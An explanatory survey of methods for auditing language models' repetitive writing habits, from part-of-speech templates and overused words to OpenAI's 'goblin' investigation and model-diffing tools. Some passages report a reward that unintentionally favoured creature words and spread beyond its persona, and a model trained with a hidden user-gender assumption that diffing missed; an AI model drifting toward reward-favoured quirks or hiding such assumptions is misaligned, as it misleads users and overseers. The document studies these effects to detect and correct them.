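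Compression ratios need more care, and an auditor shouldn't base a conclusion on them alone. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) compressed the words instead of the tags and found machine text 8.5% less compressible than human text. This is consistent with the template results, since a writer can use varied words in the same few sentence patterns. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) is harder to reconcile with them. It reports relatively high tag compression ratios for human texts, which would indicate more repetition, but human texts also scored highest on average on a separate measure of syntactic diversity.

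### How length and genre change the result

Shaib and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on summarising film reviews, writing reviews of medical evidence, and summarising news. They took 500 examples of each task and compared the outputs with human-written references. On the film task, about 95% of model outputs contained a six-tag template, compared with 46.4% of the references. The table gives the template rate for five of the models, with templates per token in brackets.

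| Source | Film reviews | Medical reviews | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 46.4% (0.040) | 83.3% (0.049) | 36.0% (0.013) |
| OLMo-7B | 97.0% (0.041) | 74.0% (0.030) | 91.2% (0.025) |
| Mistral-7B | 99.6% (0.043) | 99.5% (0.043) | 89.9% (0.029) |
| Llama-2-70B | 99.3% (0.123) | 99.7% (0.042) | 87.4% (0.027) |
| Llama-3-70B | 99.2% (0.151) | 99.5% (0.030) | 83.2% (0.024) |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% (0.041) | 95.7% (0.011) | 91.0% (0.026) |

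On film reviews, OLMo-7B has more than twice the human template rate but almost exactly the human number of templates per token. Length alone can produce this result, because the template rate is the share of texts with at least one template, and a longer text has more chances to contain one. Suppose a writer averages 0.04 templates per word and the templates occur at random. A 20-word summary would contain 0.8 templates on average, and the chance of at least one would be $1 - e^{-0.8}$, or 55%. An 80-word summary by the same writer would contain 3.2 on average, and the chance would be 96%.

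In the news task, six-tag templates appeared in 36.0% of the human summaries but in 98.4% of the full news articles, which people also wrote. None of the nine models' summaries had a rate that high.

After correcting for length, whether models write more formulaically than people depends on the task and the model. Results for film reviews varied by model, with Llama-3-70B producing nearly four times as many templates per token as the human references and Llama-2-70B about three times as many. For news summaries, all nine models had at least 1.8 times the human rate. For medical reviews, only two of the nine exceeded the human rate, and GPT-4o had less than a quarter of it. Medical reviews follow strict conventions, so people repeat sentence patterns in them too. Shaib and colleagues found that most models exceeded the human rate on this task only for templates of six tags or more.

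The measures can disagree about which model is more repetitive. Templates per token on film reviews rose from 0.047 for the smallest Llama-2 model to 0.123 for the largest, which indicates more repetition, but the compression ratio fell from 6.87 to 6.36, which indicates less. The compression ratio reflects repetition anywhere in the tags, whereas the template count covers only the 100 most common sequences. The larger models also wrote shorter summaries, which will have more templates per token if templates cluster in stock openings.

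Templates give very little evidence about a single text. On the film task, 97.0% of OLMo-7B's summaries contained a template, compared with 46.4% of the human references. On the medical task, its summaries were slightly less likely than the human references to contain one. Shaib and colleagues do not claim that templates can detect machine writing. Collecting enough outputs from a paid model can also be expensive.

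Taggers also make mistakes, particularly when a text includes another language. If a tagger labels "viewing" as a noun in one sentence and a verb in the next, it can count one pattern as two. Shaib and colleagues assume that the most frequent templates are common enough to outweigh such errors. They studied only English, so their figures may not apply to languages with freer word order or more word endings.

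### Where templates come from

Shaib and colleagues could trace the templates of OLMo-7B because its developers had published its training data and copies of the model saved during training. They measured each copy's perplexity, which is $e^L$ for the loss $L$ and is lower for text the model predicts better. The first copy, saved after 4 billion tokens of training, had a perplexity of about 200 on text that matched templates and about 500 on random six-word sequences.

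They then tagged a 10-billion-token sample of the pre-training data and listed its 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. About 75% of OLMo's templates were on the list, compared with 34% of random sequences. The templates were also much more common, with a median rank of about 338, compared with 9,651 for the random sequences.

This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. A chart in Shaib and colleagues shows that 73% of the templates in human-written text were also on the list, although the abstract gives 35% for human-authored text. OLMo's templates were also nearly as common in the fine-tuning data, at 73%. Much of the overlap may exist because some sentence patterns are common throughout English. The early fall in perplexity is better evidence that the model learned these templates in pre-training. Template frequencies can still differ between models, and researchers have used those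 differences to identify a student model's teacher.

Making word choice more random had little effect on the templates. Shaib and colleagues varied the temperature and a second setting, top-p, which limits the choice to the most probable tokens. Across the settings, 96.8% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. When OLMo wrote without a task, the figure was 74.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Randomness mostly changes individual words and often leaves the sentence pattern the same. But apart from the default and no randomness, Shaib and colleagues tested only temperatures between 0.8 and 0.95, so a much higher temperature could have a larger effect.

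With no randomness and no task, the compression ratio was 702.8, compared with about 6 at the other settings. The model presumably wrote the same text every time, since it always started from the same point and chose the most probable token. An auditor who turns randomness off to make results repeatable needs varied prompts to avoid identical outputs.

Tags can also reveal a looser kind of copying. Researchers usually say a model has memorised a passage if it reproduces the exact words when given the beginning. Shaib and colleagues counted a passage as memorised in style if the model reproduced its exact sequence of tags. They took 100-token passages that recurred often in OLMo's training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the original. The model reproduced the words of 5.3% of passages and the tags of 6.4%.

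The second figure includes the exact copies, so the looser definition adds only about one passage in a hundred. In those added passages, the model typically swapped in synonyms or different numbers. One original described an account "owner" and the model wrote "proprietor". Another gave industrial rents of \$5.94 and \$5.63 per square foot, and the model repeated the sentences with \$13.92 in both places. A search for copied text would miss these passages, and a reader might mistake the new figure for a fact about the property market. Shaib and colleagues chose passages that recur often, so the rates for ordinary training text could be much lower.

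### Grammar beyond tag sequences

Tags don't record how words group together. In "She saw the man with the telescope", either she or the man could have the telescope, and the tags are the same in both readings. To tell the readings apart, an analyst needs a parser, a program that arranges a sentence into a tree of phrases within phrases.

Ju, Blix and Williams (2025), in *Domain Regeneration*, used parsers to compare human and model text on a very large scale. They gave models, mainly Llama-2-70B, the first 256 words of Wikipedia articles or the first 180 words of news articles, and had the models write the rest. For a third set, from a forum where people explain things simply, the models received only the question. For each sentence, Ju and colleagues measured:

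- the depth of the tree
- the number of different phrase types
- the number of different grammatical relations between words
- the Yngve score, which is higher when a sentence places more material before its main parts.

The averages were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than in human writing, but the models' sentences nearly always varied less. The one clear exception was the forum answers, where tree depth varied about as much as in human writing. The models also wrote fewer highly complex sentences, as measured by phrase types and Yngve scores. Their sentence lengths varied less too, and longer sentences tend to have more complicated trees, so some of the reduced grammatical variation may just reflect a shortage of very long sentences.

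An auditor can express the variety of constructions as one number with the Shannon index, which ecologists use for the variety of species:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of all constructions that belong to type $i$. Two types used equally often give $H = 0.69$, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.33. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, analysed news paragraphs with a grammar of English that linguists had written by hand. They compared the *New York Times* with six models from 2023. The overall mix of constructions clearly separated the human texts from the models' texts, but no single frequent construction differed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

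They also compared 12 individual journalists. The journalists differed more from one another than any of them did from a model, which suggests that the models write something like an average of human grammar. However, some of the journalists had contributed little more than 100 sentences, and rates from such small samples are noisy, which would make the journalists look more different from one another than they are.

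*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with later models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and with *New York Times* paragraphs from 2025. The range of constructions the journalists used had hardly changed since 2023, but the later models used a narrower range than the earlier ones. The clearest change was in sentences of up to 15 tokens, which made up 32% of the journalists' sentences in 2025 and 35% to 39% of the earlier models', but only 1% to 4% of the later models'. The later models' sentences were longer on average, yet the grammar software successfully analysed more of them than of the journalists'.

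Gude and colleagues suspect instruction training, but their comparison changed several things at once. The earlier models had no such training and were given a text to continue. The later ones were instructed to write as a professional journalist, in a paragraph of "two-three" sentences. Having to summarise a news story in so few sentences could itself discourage short ones.

*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between the same Llama 3.1 models before and after instruction training. It measured how many grammatical rules a continuation shared with the text just before it. Both instruction-trained versions shared more than people did, and by a wider margin than the versions without that training. The analysis also compared each continuation with a randomly chosen text, to test whether the models were echoing the preceding text.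 Continuations overlapped more with the preceding text than with the random one, but this gap was smaller after instruction training. The instruction-trained models thus seem to favour certain constructions whatever text comes before, and to echo that text less.

For newer models, recent studies have mostly counted single tags, which can show a shift in grammar but not a repeated sequence. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays before and after revision. GPT-5 mini increased nouns by 27% and coordinating conjunctions such as "and" by 88%, and cut pronouns by 61%, while people revising essays typically changed any class of word by less than 5%. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared how models and people play patients for medical training. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the human mix of tags but differed significantly on 6 of 13. All the models, including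 GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used fewer fillers and interjections than people did. Neither result shows whether these models repeat six-tag templates as often as 2023 and 2024 models did, so an auditor would have to run the template count on them to find out.

### Sentence patterns as a shortcut to answers

Models also learn from the sentence patterns in prompts. If geography questions in the training data tend to follow one pattern, a model can use that pattern as a clue to the answer without properly interpreting the question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same part-of-speech tags.

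That example alone doesn't prove that the model relied on the pattern, because the model may associate Paris with France. To separate the two explanations, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 made-up examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern. They tested the models on the original wording, synonyms, antonyms, random words of the same part of speech, and a paraphrase that changed the pattern. They also moved each pattern to a different subject area. A model that relied only on associations between names would do equally well after the move.

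The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these shares of expected answers:

| Wording | Usual subject area | Different subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The model gave the expected answer as often with antonyms as with synonyms, even though the antonyms changed the meaning of the question. Its performance fell by more than half when the original wording appeared with a different subject area. Both results suggest it had linked the pattern to the subject. But with random words, the model usually failed to give the expected answer. The pattern had a strong effect only when the sentence still read as ordinary English, so the nonsense question about Paris isn't typical of this experiment.

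Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested models they had not trained. On one set of prompts about the sentiment of short messages, GPT-4o's score with synonyms was 0.69 for patterns that counted as familiar and 0.36 for other patterns. The scores were 0.85 and 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B, and both were 0.33 for Llama-4-Maverick.

These results are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment. A pattern counted as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, so the familiar group consisted of successes and the other group of failures. Some gap would probably appear on a second test even if the model had learned no link between pattern and subject. The researchers also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on these prompts, and they tested no reasoning models. An auditor can easily guard against the problem by asking each question in several sentence patterns. If the answers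 change with the pattern, a score from a single wording is a poor measure of what the model understands.

### Structure above the sentence

A model can vary its sentences and still put the parts of every response in the same order. To detect this, researchers label longer passages by their purpose, such as giving advice or making a proposal, and then look for repeated sequences of labels. The counting is similar to template detection, but a person or a model has to read each passage for meaning to label it, so the reliability of the result depends on how accurately they do this.

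In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. They divided each reply into supportive moves, which they call tactics, and gave each of the ten kinds a letter. The letters include P for paraphrasing what the person wrote, V for validating their feelings, A for advice, I for information, E for encouraging the person, R for suggesting another way to see the situation, and X for expressing the writer's own emotion.

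Take an invented reply: "You've had three bad nights in a row. Anyone would be worn out. Try going to bed an hour earlier. Most adults need at least seven hours. You'll get through this." Its sequence is P V A I E. Gueorguieva and colleagues searched for a pattern that would match as many model replies as possible, and arrived at this one:

`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

Square brackets mean any of the letters inside, a plus sign means one or more times, and a question mark means the item is optional. Replies that end partway through the pattern can also match. The invented reply fits the first part of the pattern, with P V, then A I, then E. A reply that began with the writer's own experience of insomnia would fail immediately, because the pattern has no letter for self-disclosure.

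In the first study, the pattern matched between 83% and 90% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and 40% of replies from paid human writers with a background in psychology. Both the models and the people used between five and six different tactics per reply, so the models differed from the people mainly in which tactics they chose and how they ordered them. Human raters also found the models' replies more empathic, so a predictable structure doesn't necessarily make a reply worse for the person who receives it.

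Gueorguieva and colleagues had built the pattern from those same replies, so they tested it again on 1,000 new posts with newer models from the same three families. It matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and only 6% of the human ones. The human rate probably fell from 40% to 6% because different people were writing. The new replies came from Reddit users, 68% of whom shared something about themselves, compared with 17% of the paid writers in the first test. The paid writers are the better baseline for an assistant that answers on request.

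*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) looked for the same ten tactics in longer conversations and found that models tend to repeat them from one turn to the next. An audit that collects only first replies would miss this repetition.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, found a similar regularity in opinion essays. They took 195 *New York Times* debates, in which invited writers answered questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, and put the same questions to five models from different companies. A language model labelled each paragraph by its role in the argument, such as thesis, support, concession or proposal, and the researchers counted which role followed which. After a supporting paragraph, the models moved to a proposal 29.4% of the time and the human writers 12.3%. The human writers more often continued with further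 support (50.5% compared with 36.0%). In a comparison with longer essays from the *Boston Review*, the models again moved to proposals more than twice as often as the human writers.

Asking for variety made little difference. Kim and colleagues told the models to vary their claims and the flow of their arguments as widely as possible, but 89.7% of the resulting paragraphs were still straightforward argument, compared with 71.5% of the human paragraphs, which included more explanation and storytelling. As with temperature and templates, varying one part of the writing did not vary its structure.

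Other kinds of text show the same tendency. *QUDsim* (2025) found that models' obituaries for different people were more alike in structure than human-written ones, even when the models' obituaries shared little content. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) compared introductions to applied linguistics papers with versions that models had written for the same papers. It used a standard list of the steps in an introduction, such as describing the field, identifying a gap and presenting the new work. The models included most of the steps, while human authors selected some, and the models varied the order less. Rewording the sentences would not change that order. The comparison covered only applied linguistics, and what counts as a normal introduction varies between disciplines.

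## Finding overused words and phrases and tracing their cause

Template searches pick up repeated grammar, but many of the habits that annoy readers are particular words, names and stock phrases. To find these, an auditor compares how often a model uses an expression with how often people use it in similar writing:

$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{baseline}}(p)}$$

Here $f$ is the rate of the expression $p$, for example in occurrences per million words. If a model writes "tapestry" 60 times per million words and people write it 3 times, the over-representation ratio is 20.

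*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) reports this ratio for 2,000 texts that Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, wrote from Reddit creative-writing prompts. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as common in these texts as in human text, "unsettlingly" 3,833 times and "shimmered" 2,882 times.

Ratios this large depend heavily on the baseline. People hardly ever write "Elara", so its baseline rate is close to zero, and dividing by it gives an unstable result. Suppose a word occurs 50 times in a million words of model text, and the baseline has ten million words. If the word occurs once in the baseline, the ratio is 500. If it occurs twice, the ratio is 250, and if it never occurs, the ratio is undefined. Adding half an occurrence to every count avoids dividing by zero, but the ratios for zero, one and two baseline occurrences would still be 1,010, 337 and 202.

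A safer remedy is to leave out very rare words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) considered only words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts, or over 100 abstracts a year. They also counted how many abstracts contained a word instead of how many times it occurred. This way of counting matters in fiction too, since a single story about Elara might use her name 40 times.

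Kobak and colleagues also calculated the gap between the two rates, because a ratio understates changes in common words. A word that goes from 0.1% of texts to 1% has a ratio of 10 and a gap of 0.9 percentage points. A word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.2 but a gap of 10 points, so readers will see the extra uses far more often.

The genre of the baseline also affects the ratio. For single words, Paech and colleagues compared the model's fiction with a general list of English word frequencies. Part of the ratio for "stammered" (2,043) must therefore come from the word being more common in fiction than in news reports.

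### From words to phrases and patterns

For phrases, Paech and colleagues used a closer baseline of Reddit stories and older books from Project Gutenberg. They removed the most common words, such as "the" and "against", and counted pairs and triples of the words that remained. The triple "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as common in Gemma's writing as in the baseline. It covers both "her heart hammered against her ribs" and "his heart hammered in his ribs".

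Finding sentence patterns such as "not X but Y" requires a search that allows different words in place of X and Y, which programmers write as a regular expression. For example, `not just [^.]+, it's` matches "not just", then any characters except a full stop, then a comma and "it's". It finds "It's not just about taste, it's about safety" but misses "This isn't about taste. It's about safety", so an auditor needs several expressions to cover the variations. Paech and colleagues found such patterns up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. That ratio is much lower than the one for "Elara", but the pattern fits any subject, so users will see it in far more responses.

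### Whether the context calls for the expression

A high ratio shows that a model uses an expression more than people do, but not that any particular use is unnecessary. Wu and colleagues sort verbal tics into seven categories and give questions for judging each one in context:

| Category | Example | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | "Delve", "intricate" | Is the word more common than in matched texts, and does it make a necessary distinction? |
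| Stock framing | Set openings, closing offers of help | Does it help the reader, or appear whatever the task? |
| Rhetorical template | "Not X but Y", inflated importance | Does it advance the argument or just add emphasis? |
| Praise and validation | Approval of every question or plan | Is the praise in proportion, and did the model assess the claim? |
| Canned empathy | The same reassurance for different troubles | Does it address this person's situation? |
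| Local repetition | The same explanation twice | Does it teach or summarise, or only slow the reader down? |
| Excessive elaboration | Preambles, caveats, restatements | How much relevant information does the reader get for the effort? |

They recommend reporting two rates for each pattern:

$$I = \frac{\text{responses with the pattern}}{\text{all responses}} \qquad U = \frac{\text{responses with an unwarranted use}}{\text{all responses}}$$

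Suppose 60 of 200 responses contain a "not X but Y" contrast, and readers judge that 24 of those have at least one contrast that corrects something nobody believed. Then $I$ is 30% and $U$ is 12%. A program can calculate $I$, but people or a model must read each match to determine $U$, and they will sometimes disagree. Wu and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish how often the readers agreed. They also recommend finding candidate patterns in one sample and testing them in another, as with any long list of features.

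Wu and colleagues checked which models eight developers offered on 1 October 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and found few comparable measurements of their verbal habits. The stronger studies tested earlier models, and the evidence on current ones was mostly user posts, many without the prompts or the outputs. For Grok 4.7, for example, they found only three comments in one forum thread, about long preambles, strained metaphors and repeated explanations. Other users praised recent models, including Opus 5.5, for clearer prose. The ratios for Gemma 3 may therefore be a poor guide to models in use now. English word lists also transfer poorly to other languages, such as Chinese.

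### Removing a model's habits, and the cost

Paech and colleagues automated the whole process with software that collects a model's outputs, ranks words and phrases by over-representation, and puts the highest-ranked ones on a list of banned expressions. They tested lists of up to 8,000 expressions.

The obvious way to ban an expression is to stop the model from choosing its first token. If the model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" this way also bans every other word that begins with the token "cat". With 8,000 expressions banned this way, Gemma's score for writing quality fell from 67.8 out of 100 to 28.

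The Antislop sampler instead waits until the model has written the whole expression. It then goes back to the first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model choose again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s},$$

where $s$ is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. A weak ban still lets the model use a word that it really needs. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, $s$ is 0.2, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next best word, "Mural", 0.0005. The ban reduces "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" still has only about 5% of that probability, and the sampler ignores any word with less than 10% of the leader's, so the model writes "Tapestry" anyway.

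At full strength, the sampler removed every banned expression without lowering the quality score. However, going back and rewriting cut generation speed by 69% with 1,000 banned expressions, so a text would take about 3 times as long to write on the same hardware. With 8,000, speed fell by 96% and a text would take about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues regard 8,000 as a stress test that most users wouldn't need.

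Their other remedy, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), retrains the model so that it runs at its normal speed. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example made up of the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. Training raises the alternatives above the rejected token until they lead by a set margin, then stops. It also penalises changes to the scores of all other tokens, to limit damage to the rest of the model's abilities. Paech and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train a model on preferred and rejected answers. These are some of their results for Gemma 3 12B:

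| Version | Banned expressions removed | Writing quality | Long stories | Word variety | MMLU (knowledge test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 | 0.590 |
| FTPO, 2,000 banned | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 | 0.559 |
| FTPO, 8,000 banned | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 | 0.592 |
| DPO, 2,000 banned | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 | 0.541 |
| DPO, 8,000 banned | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 | 0.571 |

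FTPO removed more of the banned expressions than DPO at both lengths and did much less harm, although the version with 2,000 expressions lost three points on the knowledge test. It worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which preference training damaged more easily. Paech and colleagues retrained only that model's final layer and removed 66% of the banned expressions.

Other language models scored the writing, so human readers might rank the versions differently. The removal rates cover only the expressions on the list. One training example replaces "Elara" with Madelyne, Nadia, Freya or Isolde, and any of these could become the next overused name. The scores for word variety suggest that the model did not settle on a few substitutes, but an auditor should profile the retrained model again to check.

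### Excess vocabulary in scientific papers

Auditors can also use overused words to estimate how much of a large collection of texts was written with a model's help. Kobak and colleagues did this for 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word, they extended a straight line through its 2021 and 2022 frequencies to 2024 to predict how common the word would have been without ChatGPT. They named the method after studies of excess deaths in the pandemic.

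In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as predicted, and the share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than predicted. Kobak and colleagues ran the same analysis on earlier years to check whether such jumps were normal. They found 190 excess words in 2021, nearly all related to the papers' subjects, such as "pandemic". In 2024 they found 454, of which 379 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new research topic would not explain a sudden increase in words like "showcasing" and "underscores".

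If models caused the excess use of "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. To raise this minimum, Kobak and colleagues counted the abstracts that contained at least one of a group of words. A group of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a group of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two to estimate that models processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024.

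The true share is probably higher, because a model can edit an abstract without adding any of these words, and because some edited abstracts would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, corrected for the abstracts that would have contained the words anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of texts that a model processed, $q$ the share of all texts that contain a marker word, and $p_h$ and $p_m$ the shares among purely human and model-processed texts. Then

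$$q = (1-\beta)\,p_h + \beta\,p_m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = \frac{q-p_h}{p_m-p_h} \ge \frac{q-p_h}{1-p_h}.$$

The inequality holds because $p_m$ can't exceed 1. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained "these", against a predicted 33%. The simple gap is 17 points, but the corrected minimum is $0.17/0.67$, or 25%. Holzwarth and colleagues then looked for a group of words large enough that nearly every processed text would contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

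They estimated that models had helped with 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. The better formula may explain only part of the difference from the earlier 13.5%, because they also studied a different collection, made up of open-access papers with standard sections. Their December estimate for full papers was 89%, which counts a paper if a model edited any part of it. For random 255-word passages, the December estimates were 68% in Discussion sections and 32% in Methods.

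The estimates assume that human vocabulary would have continued its 2018–2022 trend. This assumption becomes less certain each year, as some people adopt words that models overuse and others avoid them. Comparisons between countries are also uncertain. The 2025 estimates were 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, but Kobak and colleagues point out that native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's odd word choices.

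An editor can't use any of these figures to tell whether a model processed a particular abstract. Suppose the 68% estimate is exactly right. By the formula above, "these" would then appear in 58% of processed abstracts and 33% of the others. The chance that a model processed an abstract would be 79% if it contains "these" and 57% if it doesn't, both close to the 68% for a random abstract. A rarer word such as "delves" is stronger evidence, but most processed abstracts don't contain it, and some authors like the word or have picked it up from their reading. Even an editor who guessed correctly wouldn't know whether the model polished one sentence or wrote the whole abstract.

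### The goblin case

A ratio can show that a model overuses a word, but finding out why usually requires access to the model's training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually full account of such an investigation.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to include those words. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not look especially alarming at the time. OpenAI has not published the underlying rate.

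With GPT-5.4, the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI split the counts by personality, a setting that lets users choose ChatGPT's manner. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other settings together produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of mentions, so a Nerdy response contained

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

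times as many goblins as a response elsewhere. If the word had simply been fashionable on the internet, OpenAI would have expected a more even spread.

The habit also grew in other playful settings. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% in Nerdy, 737% in Quirky and 265% in Friendly, and fell in Efficient and Professional.

This split narrowed OpenAI's search but did not establish the cause. The instructions for Nerdy were to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, which might be enough to make the model mention goblins occasionally. Users who choose a nerdy personality may also ask about fantasy games more often.

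OpenAI next examined the rewards used in reinforcement learning. It used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, which rules out differences in topic. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, this would have happened in about half of them. The comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the reward, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too. But training would have made goblins more common in either case.

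The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so it didn't directly explain goblins elsewhere. OpenAI found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions, and concluded that the habit had transferred. It also said later training could have strengthened the habit. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, so a word that became common during reinforcement learning can enter the examples and become more common still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The search also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI didn't measure how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

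Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned small models to mention goblins under one system prompt and then tested them under others. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but more distinctive training prompts sometimes contained it. The researchers repeated the experiment with three other habits, for a total of 120 fine-tuned models. Before each training run, they measured how far the prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Larger shifts were associated with habits that stayed more closely tied to the training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. These models learned from examples instead of rewards, so the experiment supports OpenAI's general explanation but doesn't test its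 details.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer objected that this treats the symptom, which is true of the instruction but not of the changes to training.

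Shortly before OpenAI published its account of the goblins, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* tried to explain them from outside the company. It cites evidence from Arena, a site where people compare models, that creature words were becoming more common. Its author then spent about an hour testing five GPT models with short questions. When asked without a system prompt what they would discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 responses, and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took this as evidence that training was not the cause, but it was. Most of the tests asked for a single word, while the habit appeared in metaphors. The samples were also very small. A habit that occurs in 5% of responses has a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of ten.

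OpenAI discovered the overuse of "goblin" because one researcher had happened to notice a few instances. Complaints about overfamiliarity would not have led anyone to count the word, and an auditor using a standard list of tics would have looked for words like "delve" instead. Models may overuse other words that no one has thought to check.

### Finding habits without a list

The simplest method that doesn't need a list is to compare the frequency of every word in the vocabulary, as Kobak and colleagues did. But a word such as "goblin", at 2.75 times its earlier rate, is easy to miss among all the words that rose for ordinary reasons. In 2017, for example, "zika" was 40 times as common in abstracts as expected. Someone therefore has to read through the results, and a word count won't find habits that the model expresses in different words each time.

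Other methods have a language model describe the differences. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 prompts from real conversations to two models. A third model listed the differences between each pair of responses. A program then grouped similar differences, and a model summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". A judge model tested the hypotheses on 500 prompts not used to generate them.

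A discovery method applied to two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite found differences that Google had not documented. The newer preview version used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version was more conversational. Simple counts confirmed the main results. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's responses and 0.7% of the stable version's, and typeset equations appeared in 11.1% of the preview version's and 5.2% of the stable version's. Once a discovery method has suggested what to count, an auditor can use ordinary form checks.

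The method failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female. It reported only that the model's responses were shorter and worse. The assumption never showed in the responses to these prompts, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare sets of responses that relies less on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Jiang and colleagues passed responses through one "reader" model, recorded which of about 61,500 labelled features each response activated, and looked for features that were much more common in one set than in another. The responses can come from any model, because the method uses only the reader's activity. Compared with nine other models,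 Grok-4's rate of inviting further interaction was 46 percentage points higher, and its rate of clarifying ambiguities was 20 points higher. Methods that relied only on language models cost two to eight times as much.

Jiang and colleagues also used the features to search training data, much as OpenAI did for goblins. They found that math prompts in a certain format led the open model Tulu 3 to write "I hope it is correct", a phrase it had learned from its training examples.

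Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches and found that the autoencoder tended to pick out smaller details. Where the language model reported more tables, the autoencoder reported more of the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. Kempf and colleagues generally prefer the broader descriptions, but the finer ones seem better suited to verbal tics, which are often a single word.

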